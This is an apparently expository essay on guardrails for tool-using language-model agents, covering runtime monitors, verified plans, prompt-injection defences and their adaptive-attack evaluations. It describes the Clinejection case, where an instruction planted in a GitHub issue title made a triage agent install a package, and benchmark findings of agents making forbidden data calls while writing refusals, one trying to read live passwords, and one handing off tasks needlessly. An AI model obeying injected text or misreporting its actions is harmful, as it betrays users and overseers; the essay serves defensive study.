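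The verifier also differed from Agent-C's solver. It was the same small model that had proposed the action, with a few rules in its prompt and no access to the database beyond what the agent had already looked up. Agent-C's solver doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, and its rules use the database records. For example, an agent can open an order only if it belongs to the customer the agent has identified. Searching for "John Doe" would not let the agent open another customer's order, because the names wouldn't match. Sah and colleagues similarly propose that software, not a model, should reject any identifier that no earlier tool call returned.

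The effect of a block depends on the task and on what the agent does next. *$\tau$-bench* measures success by the final state of the database. If a customer has no right to cancel, the correct final state is an unchanged booking, so blocking the cancellation is nearly enough to succeed. If the customer has that right but the agent forgot to confirm who was calling, a block helps only if the agent then asks and tries again. Agent-C gives the model several chances to find a permitted call before anything runs, and its gains suggest that the Qwen models often found one. In the other study, whenever an agent used up its three attempts, the verifier rejected all of them for the same reason, which suggests that the agent kept repeating its mistake.

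## The case for proving under assumptions and monitoring them

A monitor that checks one call at a time can allow calls that leave a task with no permitted ending. Suppose a customer wants to swap one trip for another, and the agent books the new trip before it tries to cancel the old one. If the customer has already flown part of the old trip, the monitor blocks the cancellation, and the customer now has two trips. A proof about the plan could have exposed this before the first call, because one path through the plan ends with both trips active. But the proof would rest on assumptions about the tools, the values and the agent, any of which may be false in a particular run. Some researchers therefore combine the two methods by checking the proof's assumptions during the run.

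### A monitor derived from a proof

Before language-model agents existed, engineers developed this combination of proof and monitoring for cars, robots and other machines controlled by software. A safety proof for such a machine is about a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that the proof covers the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) note that every model deviates from the real world. They wrote in an earlier version of the paper that nothing is guaranteed if the real system doesn't fit the model.

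Their solution is to build a monitor out of the model itself. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, summarises the method in two parts:

1. Before the machine runs, engineers prove $A \to [\alpha]P$. This means that if condition $A$ holds at the start, then $P$ holds in every state that the model $\alpha$ can reach.
2. During the run, a monitor takes a measured state $\omega$ and a later measured state $\nu$, and tests whether $(\omega, \nu) \in [\![\alpha]\!]$, meaning that the model could have gone from $\omega$ to $\nu$.

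If $\omega$ satisfies $A$ and the test succeeds, then $\nu$ satisfies $P$. The monitor tests only whether the machine did something the model allows. It doesn't need to test $P$, because the proof shows that $P$ follows from $A$ and a successful test.

For example, suppose a robot is $d$ metres from a wall. Once a second its controller picks a speed $v$, in metres per second, that is no greater than $d$. According to the model, the robot then moves forward by at most $v$ metres, so it can't hit the wall. Write $d^+$ for the distance one second later. The question whether the model could have produced this step reduces to simple arithmetic:

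$$0 \le v \le d \quad\text{and}\quad d - v \le d^+ \le d$$

ModelPlex derives such tests from a model automatically, with a proof that they are correct. The first half concerns the controller's decision, so the monitor can test it before the motor receives the command. If the controller commands 7 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres, the monitor rejects the command and the robot brakes instead. The second half concerns the floor, so the monitor can test it only after the robot moves. If the robot sets off at 3 metres per second from 5 metres away and slides to within 1 metre of the wall, the test fails, because under the model it could get no closer than 2 metres. The robot hasn't hit anything yet, but the model is wrong about this floor. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) makes the same distinction. A fallback can repair a violation only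 if the system can discard the bad action before it has a permanent physical effect.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the proof to the program that runs on the robot. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves as the model predicts, and verified monitors check this during the run.

A passing test settles all but the last of the four facts that a template's proof leaves open, which is whether $P$ expresses what the engineers wanted. The test also needs good measurements. A robot can measure its distance from a wall, but an airline's agent can learn whether a customer has flown only by calling `none_flown`. A monitor can check the answer against the tool's contract, but it can't check whether the customer has actually flown.

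### Checks where the proof ran out

ModelPlex starts from a finished proof, which is often unavailable because complete proofs take a lot of work. *Gradual C0* (DiVincenzo, McCormack and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a function that adds an item to the end of a list. The code and the properties that a programmer wants take up 18 lines, and a conventional verifier needs another 27 lines of hints to prove those properties.

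One tool, for a small teaching version of C, lets the programmer write "?" for any missing part of a specification. The verifier may then assume whatever it needs for the proof, as long as the assumption doesn't contradict anything it has established. It inserts a run-time check wherever it makes such an assumption. This is called gradual verification.

One of their examples is a function that subtracts the balance of account `a2` from that of account `a1`. In simplified form:

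```
requires  a1.balance >= a2.balance, a2.balance >= 0, ?
    new = a1.balance - a2.balance
    a1.balance = new
ensures   a1.balance >= 0, a2.balance >= 0, ?
```

The verifier proves the promise about `a1` from the first line, because subtracting a smaller number from a larger one can't give a negative result. It can't rely on `a2` staying the same, because `a1` and `a2` could be two names for the same account. When the program writes to `a1`, the verifier therefore discards what it had established about `a2` and inserts a run-time check that the balance of `a2` is not negative. If the programmer states that the accounts are different, the verifier omits the check. The check can never fail, because `a2` is unchanged if the accounts are different, and its new balance is zero if they are the same. DiVincenzo and colleagues accept some unnecessary checks in return for a simpler verifier.

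On four common data structures, their method reduced the time spent on checking at run time by 11% to 34% on average, compared with checking everything during the run. A saving like this hardly matters for an agent, because He and colleagues found that their monitor's checks take negligible time compared with a language model's response. The median step was faster with the monitor on (about 1 second instead of 2.5), because blocking bad calls early spared the agent some detours. Adding proofs to an agent's monitor therefore needs a reason other than speed. He and colleagues' reason for *Soteria* is that a proof can look ahead.

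### Plans made of verified procedures

Soteria begins with a library of sub-plans, one for each standard procedure in a company's policy. A language model helps write them, and a verifier checks each one before it enters the library. Each sub-plan has a contract, as a tool does. For example, the cancellation sub-plan requires a valid reservation number and guarantees that the reservation ends up cancelled, or unchanged if the rules forbid cancelling it.

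If a customer writes "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planning model only has to write a short parent plan that calls the cancellation and refund sub-plans. The verifier checks the parent plan against their contracts without verifying the sub-plans again. Soteria does on a small scale what Dantas and colleagues proposed for templates in general, because one proof of the cancellation procedure covers every request that uses it.

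He and colleagues represent every plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure and whose edges make at most one tool call each. An edge may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the plan can follow that edge. The first draft of the cancellation plan has a stage for looking up the reservation, one for calculating its age, and one with two outgoing edges. The edge with the guard `hours <= 24` leads to the cancellation, and the edge with the opposite guard leads to a refusal. Soteria rejects any plan that contains a loop.

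### Three things to prove

For each stage $s$, the verifier works out a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes all the values the plan's variables could have on arrival. It builds this formula from the guards passed on the way and from the postconditions of the tools called. It then gives three kinds of proof obligation to Dafny, an automatic program verifier:

- **Tool contracts.** If the plan calls tool $a$ with arguments $v$ at stage $s$ under guard $g$, then $\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow \mathit{pre}_a(v)$. The plan never calls a tool whose precondition might be false.
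- **Progress.** Some values must be able to reach each stage, and $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n$ must hold for the guards that lead out of it. The plan never gets stuck halfway.
- **Policy compliance.** Every path through the plan must satisfy every policy rule.

For the last of these, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path, which exists only in the proof. Let $C$ be the logged calls to `cancel_reservation` and $N$ the logged calls to `none_flown`. The flown-flight rule becomes an assertion at the end of every path:

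$$\forall c \in C\ \ \exists n \in N:\quad \mathrm{step}(n) < \mathrm{step}(c)\ \wedge\ r(n) = r(c)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{out}(n) = \mathrm{true}$$

The draft plan passes the progress check at its fork, because a booking is either at most 24 hours old or older than that. It fails the policy check because, on the path that cancels, $C$ has one entry and $N$ is empty, so no $n$ exists. Dafny reports the failure, and the planning model gets the name of the broken rule and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no attempt passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.

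The first draft of the swap in the opening example would also fail if its contract required the agent to either complete the swap or leave the old trip as the only booking. A monitor that checks single calls cannot reject the booking of the new trip, because that call is permitted on its own.

### What Soteria tests during the run

A language model carries out the plan. It sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but it may call any tool it likes. A monitor makes three tests:

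1. Before each call, it tests the tool's precondition and the policy rules. If it blocks the call, the agent can look in the plan for another way forward.
2. After each call, it tests the tool's postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation whose status is not "cancelled", the monitor aborts the whole run.
3. At the end, it tests whether anything required is still missing, such as reading back a file that the agent wrote.

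He and colleagues argue that a false postcondition means the contract was wrong, so nobody can rely on a proof that used it. That is a reason to abort, even though a later step might have put things right. The same reasoning applies to the robot that slid too far towards the wall.

The policy test before each call goes beyond the combined approach in its pure form. Besides the proof's assumptions, the monitor tests every policy rule that could forbid the call, whether or not the verifier has already proved it. Soteria's guarantee against forbidden calls would therefore hold even without a plan. He and colleagues also describe a strict mode, much closer to ModelPlex. In strict mode only fully verified plans run, the software blocks any call that the plan doesn't allow at that stage, and no separate monitor tests the policy.

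### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested the ordinary mode on the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of *$\tau^2$-Bench* and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computer tasks. Using four models, they compared Soteria with an agent that had no guardrail and with three other guardrails, including AgentSpec. Conformance was 100% in every case with Soteria and ranged from 41.9% to 93.0% with the other methods. As with Agent-C, this result mainly confirms that the monitor works.

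Success, the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, is more informative. The "best other" columns show whichever of the four other methods did best:

| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best other | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
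| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The largest gain, for Opus on the retail tasks, came mainly from no longer giving up on tasks and had little to do with safety. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 53.5% of these tasks, or 46.5% if those where it broke the rules are excluded, so violations lowered its score by only 7 points. In one task it identified the customer, the order and the replacement product, then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It made the expected change to the database in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, but in all of them when it had a plan that specified when to act.

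Soteria made Opus conform perfectly on Toolathlon, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 30.2% without a guardrail to 18.6%, counting tasks as complete even if the agent broke rules. Soteria is also expensive in conversations because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents on average, compared with 3.1 cents without a guardrail.

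The table is based on one attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of Soteria's ten-point lead in the table for this model may therefore come from luck or the extra retries. Soteria still had a clear advantage in conformance, where AgentSpec scored 91.2% over the five runs.

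### What the ablation leaves open

To find out which component does the work, He and colleagues started with an agent that writes a plan nobody checks, and added one component at a time. These are the results on the 50 airline tasks:

| Components | Conformance, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Conformance, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
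| Plus verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Plus sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Plus monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plans raised conformance by three tasks for one model and by one task for the other, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the gain in conformance came from the monitor, which also raised success. Gemini completed 62% of tasks, counting those where it broke a rule, both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, so its gain in success seems to come from tasks that it used to complete by breaking a rule.

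The ablation is weaker evidence against the usefulness of proofs about plans than it looks, because it can't separate several explanations for the violations. A run can't break a rule if it follows a fully verified plan and its tools meet their contracts, so at least one of these conditions failed in every run with a violation in the second and third rows. The agent was free to leave the plan, and Soteria had only partly verified some of the plans. He and colleagues don't report how many violations came from each cause.

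In their test of sub-plans, the planning model produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns when it had the library. Without the library, it did so in 38 of 60, because it had to fit every rule into one larger plan and often needed to redesign it. If GPT-5.4-mini's plans in the ablation were about as good as those made with the library, only a few were incomplete. Yet ten of the 50 tasks contained a violation when the monitor was off, so most of the violations probably happened because the agent deviated from the plan.

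Another possible cause is that the verifier starts each plan with an empty log, even though a conversation can involve several plans. One airline rule requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to check for flown flights before it transfers the customer to a human. If one plan looks up the reservation and the next transfers the customer without this check, each plan could pass even though the conversation breaks the rule.

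The ablation also has no row for the monitor with an unverified plan, so readers can't tell how much of the final 60% and 62% depends on verification, how much on having any plan, and how much on the monitor alone.

The experiment shows that a verified plan does little for conformance if the agent can treat it as advice. It doesn't test strict mode, in which the agent has to follow the plan, and the appendix on strict mode has only a worked trace for RES123 and no benchmark results. By the proof, conformance in strict mode should be 100% as long as the contracts are accurate. But we don't know how many tasks an agent could finish if it couldn't make even a harmless extra lookup.

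### Sorting checks into before and during

CaMeL already forces the agent to follow its program, because an interpreter executes it. A proof about the program therefore applies to the run, and the remaining problem is to decide which checks can happen before it starts. *CaMeLoT* does this in four steps:

1. It translates the program into a finite graph of tool calls and branches.
2. It labels each value by origin, from trusted (text in the program itself) through user input and tool output to the quarantined model's answers. A computed value gets the least trusted label among its inputs.
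3. A model checker, a program that searches all paths through such a graph, tests rules such as "whenever the program calls `update_password`, the password is trusted".
4. If some path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and repairs the program.

CaMeL has 28 security policies for the AgentDojo tools that change something. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of them before the run. The other six depend on facts that don't exist yet, such as who has access to a shared file when the agent uses it. CaMeL's interpreter still has to check those six policies during the run, along with most rules about who may read private data.

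On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks, 22 programs failed to do what the user wanted. In 59 of the other 75 cases, CaMeL and CaMeLoT made the same decision, passing 42 programs and blocking 17. CaMeLoT passed nine that CaMeL blocked and blocked seven that CaMeL passed.

CaMeLoT blocks some safe programs because it checks them before they run, when the values they will handle are unknown. Suppose a program sends somebody the description of a calendar event. The description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it, and the program's text doesn't show who did. CaMeLoT treats all such values as tainted, so a rule against sending tainted text blocks the program even when the user wrote the description. CaMeL could look up the author during the run and allow the program to send it.

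CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions on branches and loops, and assumes the program could go either way each time. For example, a security program might request approval if a computer is important and later, under the same condition, disconnect it. CaMeLoT would reject this program because the graph includes a path that skips the approval and still disconnects the computer, even though no real run can take that path. Such a false alarm usually leads to just one more round of planning, whereas a violation that CaMeL catches halfway through a run wastes all the earlier calls.

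Ignoring conditions can also hide mistakes. For the cancellation plan, CaMeLoT could prove that the program calls `none_flown` before it cancels, but not that the call returned true. A program that reverses the test, and so cancels only partly flown trips, would therefore pass. Soteria's verifier would reject that program because $\Sigma(s)$ records the result of the call.

CaMeLoT checks the whole program in advance, so it can prove liveness properties, which no monitor can do. For example, it can prove that an agent that opens an incident ticket eventually resolves or escalates it. In a small test with seven deliberately faulty plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven, including one that never closed its ticket. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, although the rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

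The combination weakens this advantage, however, because CaMeL may block a call during the run even though CaMeLoT passed the program. If that happens after the agent opens the ticket but before it resolves it, the ticket stays open. The proof of the liveness property relies on the assumption that the program finishes, and the run-time check can prevent it from finishing.

### Two narrower proofs

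Two other systems also combine proofs with run-time checks, but a reader could easily mistake their proofs for proofs that the agent is safe.

In the system that Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe, a language model turns a request such as "never cancel a partly flown trip" into a Python function that approves or rejects actions. It also writes formal conditions for that function. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

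$$\{C_{\mathrm{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\mathrm{post}}\}$$

which means that if the preconditions hold when the function $p$ starts, the postconditions hold when it finishes. For the airline, this could establish that $p$ rejects every cancellation in which `flown` is true or `hours` exceeds 24. During the run, another call to a language model reads the agent's inputs and outputs and fills in `flown` and `hours`. If it takes the booking time from a customer's false claim, $p$ correctly approves a cancellation that the airline forbids. The proof is about the function, and a person still has to confirm that the conditions match the request.

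In tests with four models on a benchmark of attacks, no attack succeeded against either VeriGuard or a guardrail that simply asked a language model to judge each action. Agents completed 12 to 23 percentage points more of their tasks with VeriGuard than with the guardrail. Miculicich and colleagues report that the attack success rate had already fallen to zero before they added the formal verification step, so the tests don't show what the proof added.

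Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, prove that an agent's calls fit together. Their system reads the list of tools and works out which tools supply inputs to which others. A classical planner then finds the shortest sequence of calls that produces what the user asked for. Because nobody knows in advance what the tools will return, the plan records only that a value is available. In their example, a user wants weather forecasts for Paris and Nice. The plan contains only one city lookup, because one is enough to make "latitude" available. The language model adds the lookup for Nice during the run.

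Whatever the language model proposes, the software that executes the plan guarantees the following:

- Every call's preconditions hold in the recorded state when the agent makes the call.
- Every argument comes from the user's messages, an earlier tool response or a configured default, through a fixed conversion. The model never writes a value itself.
- Every request that the system marks as complete has its own successful call, which a separate check accepted.
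- If the planner has searched every possibility and found no plan, then no sequence of calls that passes the checks can complete the request.

An agent under these rules couldn't invent a reservation number. But if the customer has three reservations, it could cancel the wrong one, because a number from the customer's own profile counts as properly sourced. A language model checks whether each result matches the request, but only after the call, when the reservation has already been cancelled. The system would enforce the 24-hour rule only if a developer added it as a precondition. Shrestha and colleagues state these limits and don't claim protection against prompt injection.

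Their system did make agents more capable. On the retail tasks of *$\tau^2$-Bench*, it raised the success rate of OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b from 47.4% to 61.4%, and that of GPT-5 mini from 64.9% to 73.7%. When they replaced the planning program with a language model, the scores of the two open-weight models fell by between 4.4 and 16.8 points, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three models, the difference was clear on only one of the four benchmarks.

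## The case that no check on a prompt binds a language model

So far, every proof has been about a plan, a program or a piece of checking software rather than a prompt, although the airline agent in *$\tau$-bench* gets its whole cancellation policy from a prompt. Sceptics think this is because a prompt can influence a language model but can't bind it, so no check on the prompt's text can establish what the agent will do.

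### What a test of a prompt can show

For a prompt such as "Decide whether this customer may cancel: {message}", a developer can only estimate how often the model conforms by testing a sample of messages. Suppose she runs the prompt on 300 messages picked at random from last year's mail and sees no violations. If 1% of such messages led to a violation, her chance of seeing none would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%.

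But that estimate depends on the model, instructions and tools staying the same. It also doesn't cover a customer who keeps rewriting a message until one works, because that customer is searching for the messages a random sample is likely to miss.

### Concatenated queries and prepared statements

SQL injection, to which Meijer compared prompt injection, exploits text pasted into database queries. Suppose the airline's website looks up a booking with a query that it builds by joining strings:

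```
query = "SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE customer = 417 AND booking = " + input
```

If customer 417 types `123`, he sees his own booking, but if he types `123 OR 1=1`, the condition is true for every row and he sees everyone's bookings. This example is adapted from *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006), which gave the first formal definition of such attacks.

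Their definition uses the parse tree, which represents how the database's grammar groups the parts of a query. An input passes if some node of the tree covers exactly that input, and the node is of a kind that the developer permits, such as a number. A query is an attack if it parses but at least one input fails this test. Below, round brackets show how the database groups the conditions, and square brackets mark the customer's input:

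```
(customer = 417 AND booking = [123])
(customer = 417 AND booking = [123) OR 1=1]
```

In the first query, the input is a complete number. In the second, the input begins inside the group and ends outside it, so no node covers it, and it changes the structure of the surrounding query.

Su and Wassermann built a program called SQLCHECK that marks where each input begins and ends, parses the finished query and blocks it if an input fails the test. This took about 3 milliseconds per query. SQLCHECK checks every instance, but a prepared statement makes one check of the template sufficient:

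```
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE customer = ? AND booking = ?
```

The database parses this text with the gaps still empty and receives the values separately. The parse tree is complete by then, so an input can only fill the leaf reserved for it. This protects only the query's structure, so if the developer forgets the condition on `customer`, anyone can look up a stranger's booking by typing its number.

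An input can pass a structural check and still inject code. Ray and Ligatti (2012), in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, give the example of an attacker who types `exit()` where a query expects a PIN. The input is a complete function call, so it passes unless the developer has excluded function calls, but it runs code on the database. They propose that an input is harmless only if it ends up inside finished values, such as numbers and strings, which compute nothing. They also prove, for a simplified version of SQL, that if an application always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its queries, an attacker can find an input that injects code. Prompt templates also normally copy their inputs unchanged.

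### Why a prompt has no such structure

Meijer's comparison suggests that a similar separation could stop prompt injection. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such comparisons dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Prepared statements work because a database handles data and instructions differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

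Prompts can have some structure, so the argument needs some care. Chat software divides a model's input into messages from the developer, the user and the tools. StruQ, a defence that *LocalAlign* (2026) describes, reserves special tokens to separate commands from data, and software in front of the model stops attackers from inserting those tokens. A customer's email would then be harmless by Su and Wassermann's definition, whatever it contained, because it would always be exactly one complete "data" node.

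But their definition is useful only because a database executes the parse tree. A language model has learned from examples to treat the contents of a data message as data, more or less reliably, but nothing forces it to. A developer can therefore preserve a prompt's structure perfectly and still have no guarantee about the agent's next action.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the damage. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

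### Refusing in the reply after making the call

A test can also mislead when nobody has hidden anything in the data, because many safety tests score what a model writes and not what it does. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured the difference by giving six models mock tools in six fields, including finance, law and education, and asking for data that the models were not supposed to access. In each field, five of the seven scenarios used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules, and the other two used direct requests.

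Each scenario ran with three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to verify authorisation and explain any refusal, and one urged it to use its tools proactively. There were about 756 runs for each model and prompt. These are the shares in which the model made no forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt urging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
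| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Prompts clearly influence actions, since a few sentences about authorisation more than doubled GPT-5.2's score. But their effect is hard to predict. DeepSeek used its tools less when the prompt urged it to use them, and Cartagena and Teixeira can't explain why. Claude's lead also comes more from inactivity than from judgement. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

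Under the safety prompt, models refused in their reply but had already made a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. This happened with all six models. Such runs made up between 1.0% (Claude) and 31.3% (DeepSeek) of each model's refusals. With the prompt that urged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused. A developer who read only the replies would have counted all of these runs as successes.

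The 219 cases are weaker evidence than they seem that a model's words and actions differ. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the first reply after the last tool call, so a case counts even if the model fetched the data, recognised it as sensitive and declined to pass it on. They acknowledge this but argue that the call is itself the violation, which is fair if the query already sends something to an outside system.

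A bigger problem is that in a third of all runs, a monitor blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. If the model then reported that it couldn't help, that may have counted as a refusal. The paper's percentages imply about 1,000 refusals with a forbidden call across the three prompts, and 511 of them came from the two thirds of runs without blocking. The rate of such refusals was therefore about twice as high in runs with blocking, where many were probably just reports of a blocked call.

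One trace is still hard to dismiss. In its written reasoning, Claude identified a jailbreak and resolved not to go along with it. It then tried to read four passwords and keys for live systems, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The monitor did block the calls in that run.

### Requests that models refuse in chat

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoid the problem of timing by comparing separate runs. They wrote 2,304 prompts covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request comes in three versions: chat without tools, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus added pressure or a jailbreak. Half the requests are harmful, which gives 384 harmful triples for each model. Twenty fixed rules determine whether a tool call is unsafe, for example because it asks for protected health data or leaves out a required approval.

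Gupta and colleagues then took only the requests that a model had refused in chat, and counted how many led to an unsafe call when the model had tools:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of these, unsafe call with tools | Of these, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
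| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The highest figure, which the paper rounds to 66%, is 190 of the 289 requests that Qwen refused in chat. Without added pressure, switching from a neutral system prompt to one with safety reminders lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

All five are open-weight models well behind the frontier, so these rates are a poor guide to current commercial agents. The prompts with tools also name specific tools, unlike the chat prompts, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools themselves. That distinction matters little to a developer who tests in chat and deploys with tools.

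Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the model had tools, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, but mostly because the models stopped calling tools. When a model with the restored signal did call a tool, the call was still unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal seems to have much more effect on whether a model calls a tool than on whether the call is safe.

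### Training models to treat data as data

If markers in the input don't bind a model on their own, training might make the model respect them. StruQ trains a model on inputs with injected instructions, always using the answer to the real request as the target output. SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign also train the model not to follow the injected instructions.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, tested this kind of training on Qwen3.6-27B. Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of a set of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%. They then used an adaptive attacker, a second language model that learns from its failures against the particular model under attack. Given ten attempts at each of 1,024 test cases, it succeeded in 94.0% of them, compared with 97.9% against the model without a defence.

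Peng and colleagues think Meta-SecAlign learns too little from each example because it judges whole answers, and an answer can be partly good and partly bad. In their own method, SecOPD, the model answers an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the same input without the injection, then rates every token of the answer. Tokens that make sense only as a response to the injection get a low rating. Peng and colleagues don't claim that SecOPD solves prompt injection. The adaptive attacker, which tries to change the model's written answer, succeeded in 9.0% of cases when trained afresh against the SecOPD model. On AgentDojo, where success means a malicious tool call, 4.7% of attacks succeeded against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign, but those attacks were fixed rather than adaptive.

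In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) build the separation into the model. A language model combines information from different parts of its input through components called attention heads. In their design, software labels every token as trusted or untrusted, and a learned gate controls how much each head draws on the untrusted ones. This is closer to a prepared statement than markers are, because the gates are part of the computation. But the gates only increase or reduce the influence of untrusted text. Closing them all completely would stop a customer's email from affecting anything, but the model then couldn't read the email.

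They tested the design on a benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, first with the benchmark's fixed attacks and then with several attackers trained against different models:

| Target | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Success of the strongest trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security | 0% | 10% |
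| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 36% |

A developer who ran only the fixed attacks would have concluded that all four were equally safe. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on AgentDojo tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with the best fixed attack to 41.8% with the best adaptive one.

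The new defences' 10% is a real improvement on 85%, but it was measured against particular attackers with a particular budget. To succeed half the time, an attacker who could see inside the model needed about three times as much computation against Heads of Security as against the undefended model, so the defence made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Shilov and colleagues write that "no finite evaluation can establish security", because attackers can adapt after they have seen the defence.

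### A compromise through an issue title

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an AI agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests ("issues") that people post on the project's GitHub page. Its prompt was a template, here in simplified form:

```
You handle new issues in the Cline repository.
Issue:  {number}
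Title:  {title}
Author: {author}
```

Anyone with a GitHub account could fill in the issue title, and the agent could run shell commands. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes testing this in a copy of the repository by putting an instruction to install a software package in an issue title. The agent followed the instruction in every attempt. An attacker could then plant files in a cache that Cline's nightly release process also used, and so steal the keys for publishing new versions.

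Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the key that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. This version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and says that nobody received malicious code.

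The thief may have come in through an issue title. Khan called this the most obvious path but not a proven one, while *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent reconstruction, states that the attacker used it. The theft also needed the shared cache, and the stolen key would have been useless if Cline had revoked it.

A reviewer could have read the template many times without finding a fault in its wording. The danger came from the instantiation context: who could fill the gap in the template, which tools the agent had, and what else shared its cache. Even the agent's GitHub permissions looked modest, because it could only read the repository and write to issues. Cline made its repairs without changing the wording. It removed the agent, stopped the release process from using the cache, and eventually revoked the right key.

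### Replies to the sceptics

Models are getting harder to manipulate. Choi and colleagues report that AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.2 only 0.2% of the time, a rate that would have been remarkable a few years earlier. Attackers that Shilov and colleagues had trained against other models succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna at most 6% of the time. The models in *Mind the GAP* are nearly a year old, and newer ones may well do better. This progress answers the part of the sceptical case about how often agents go wrong, and a low enough rate may be all the airline needs for an agent that receives messages only from honest customers.

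It doesn't help much against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent $p = 1\%$ chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

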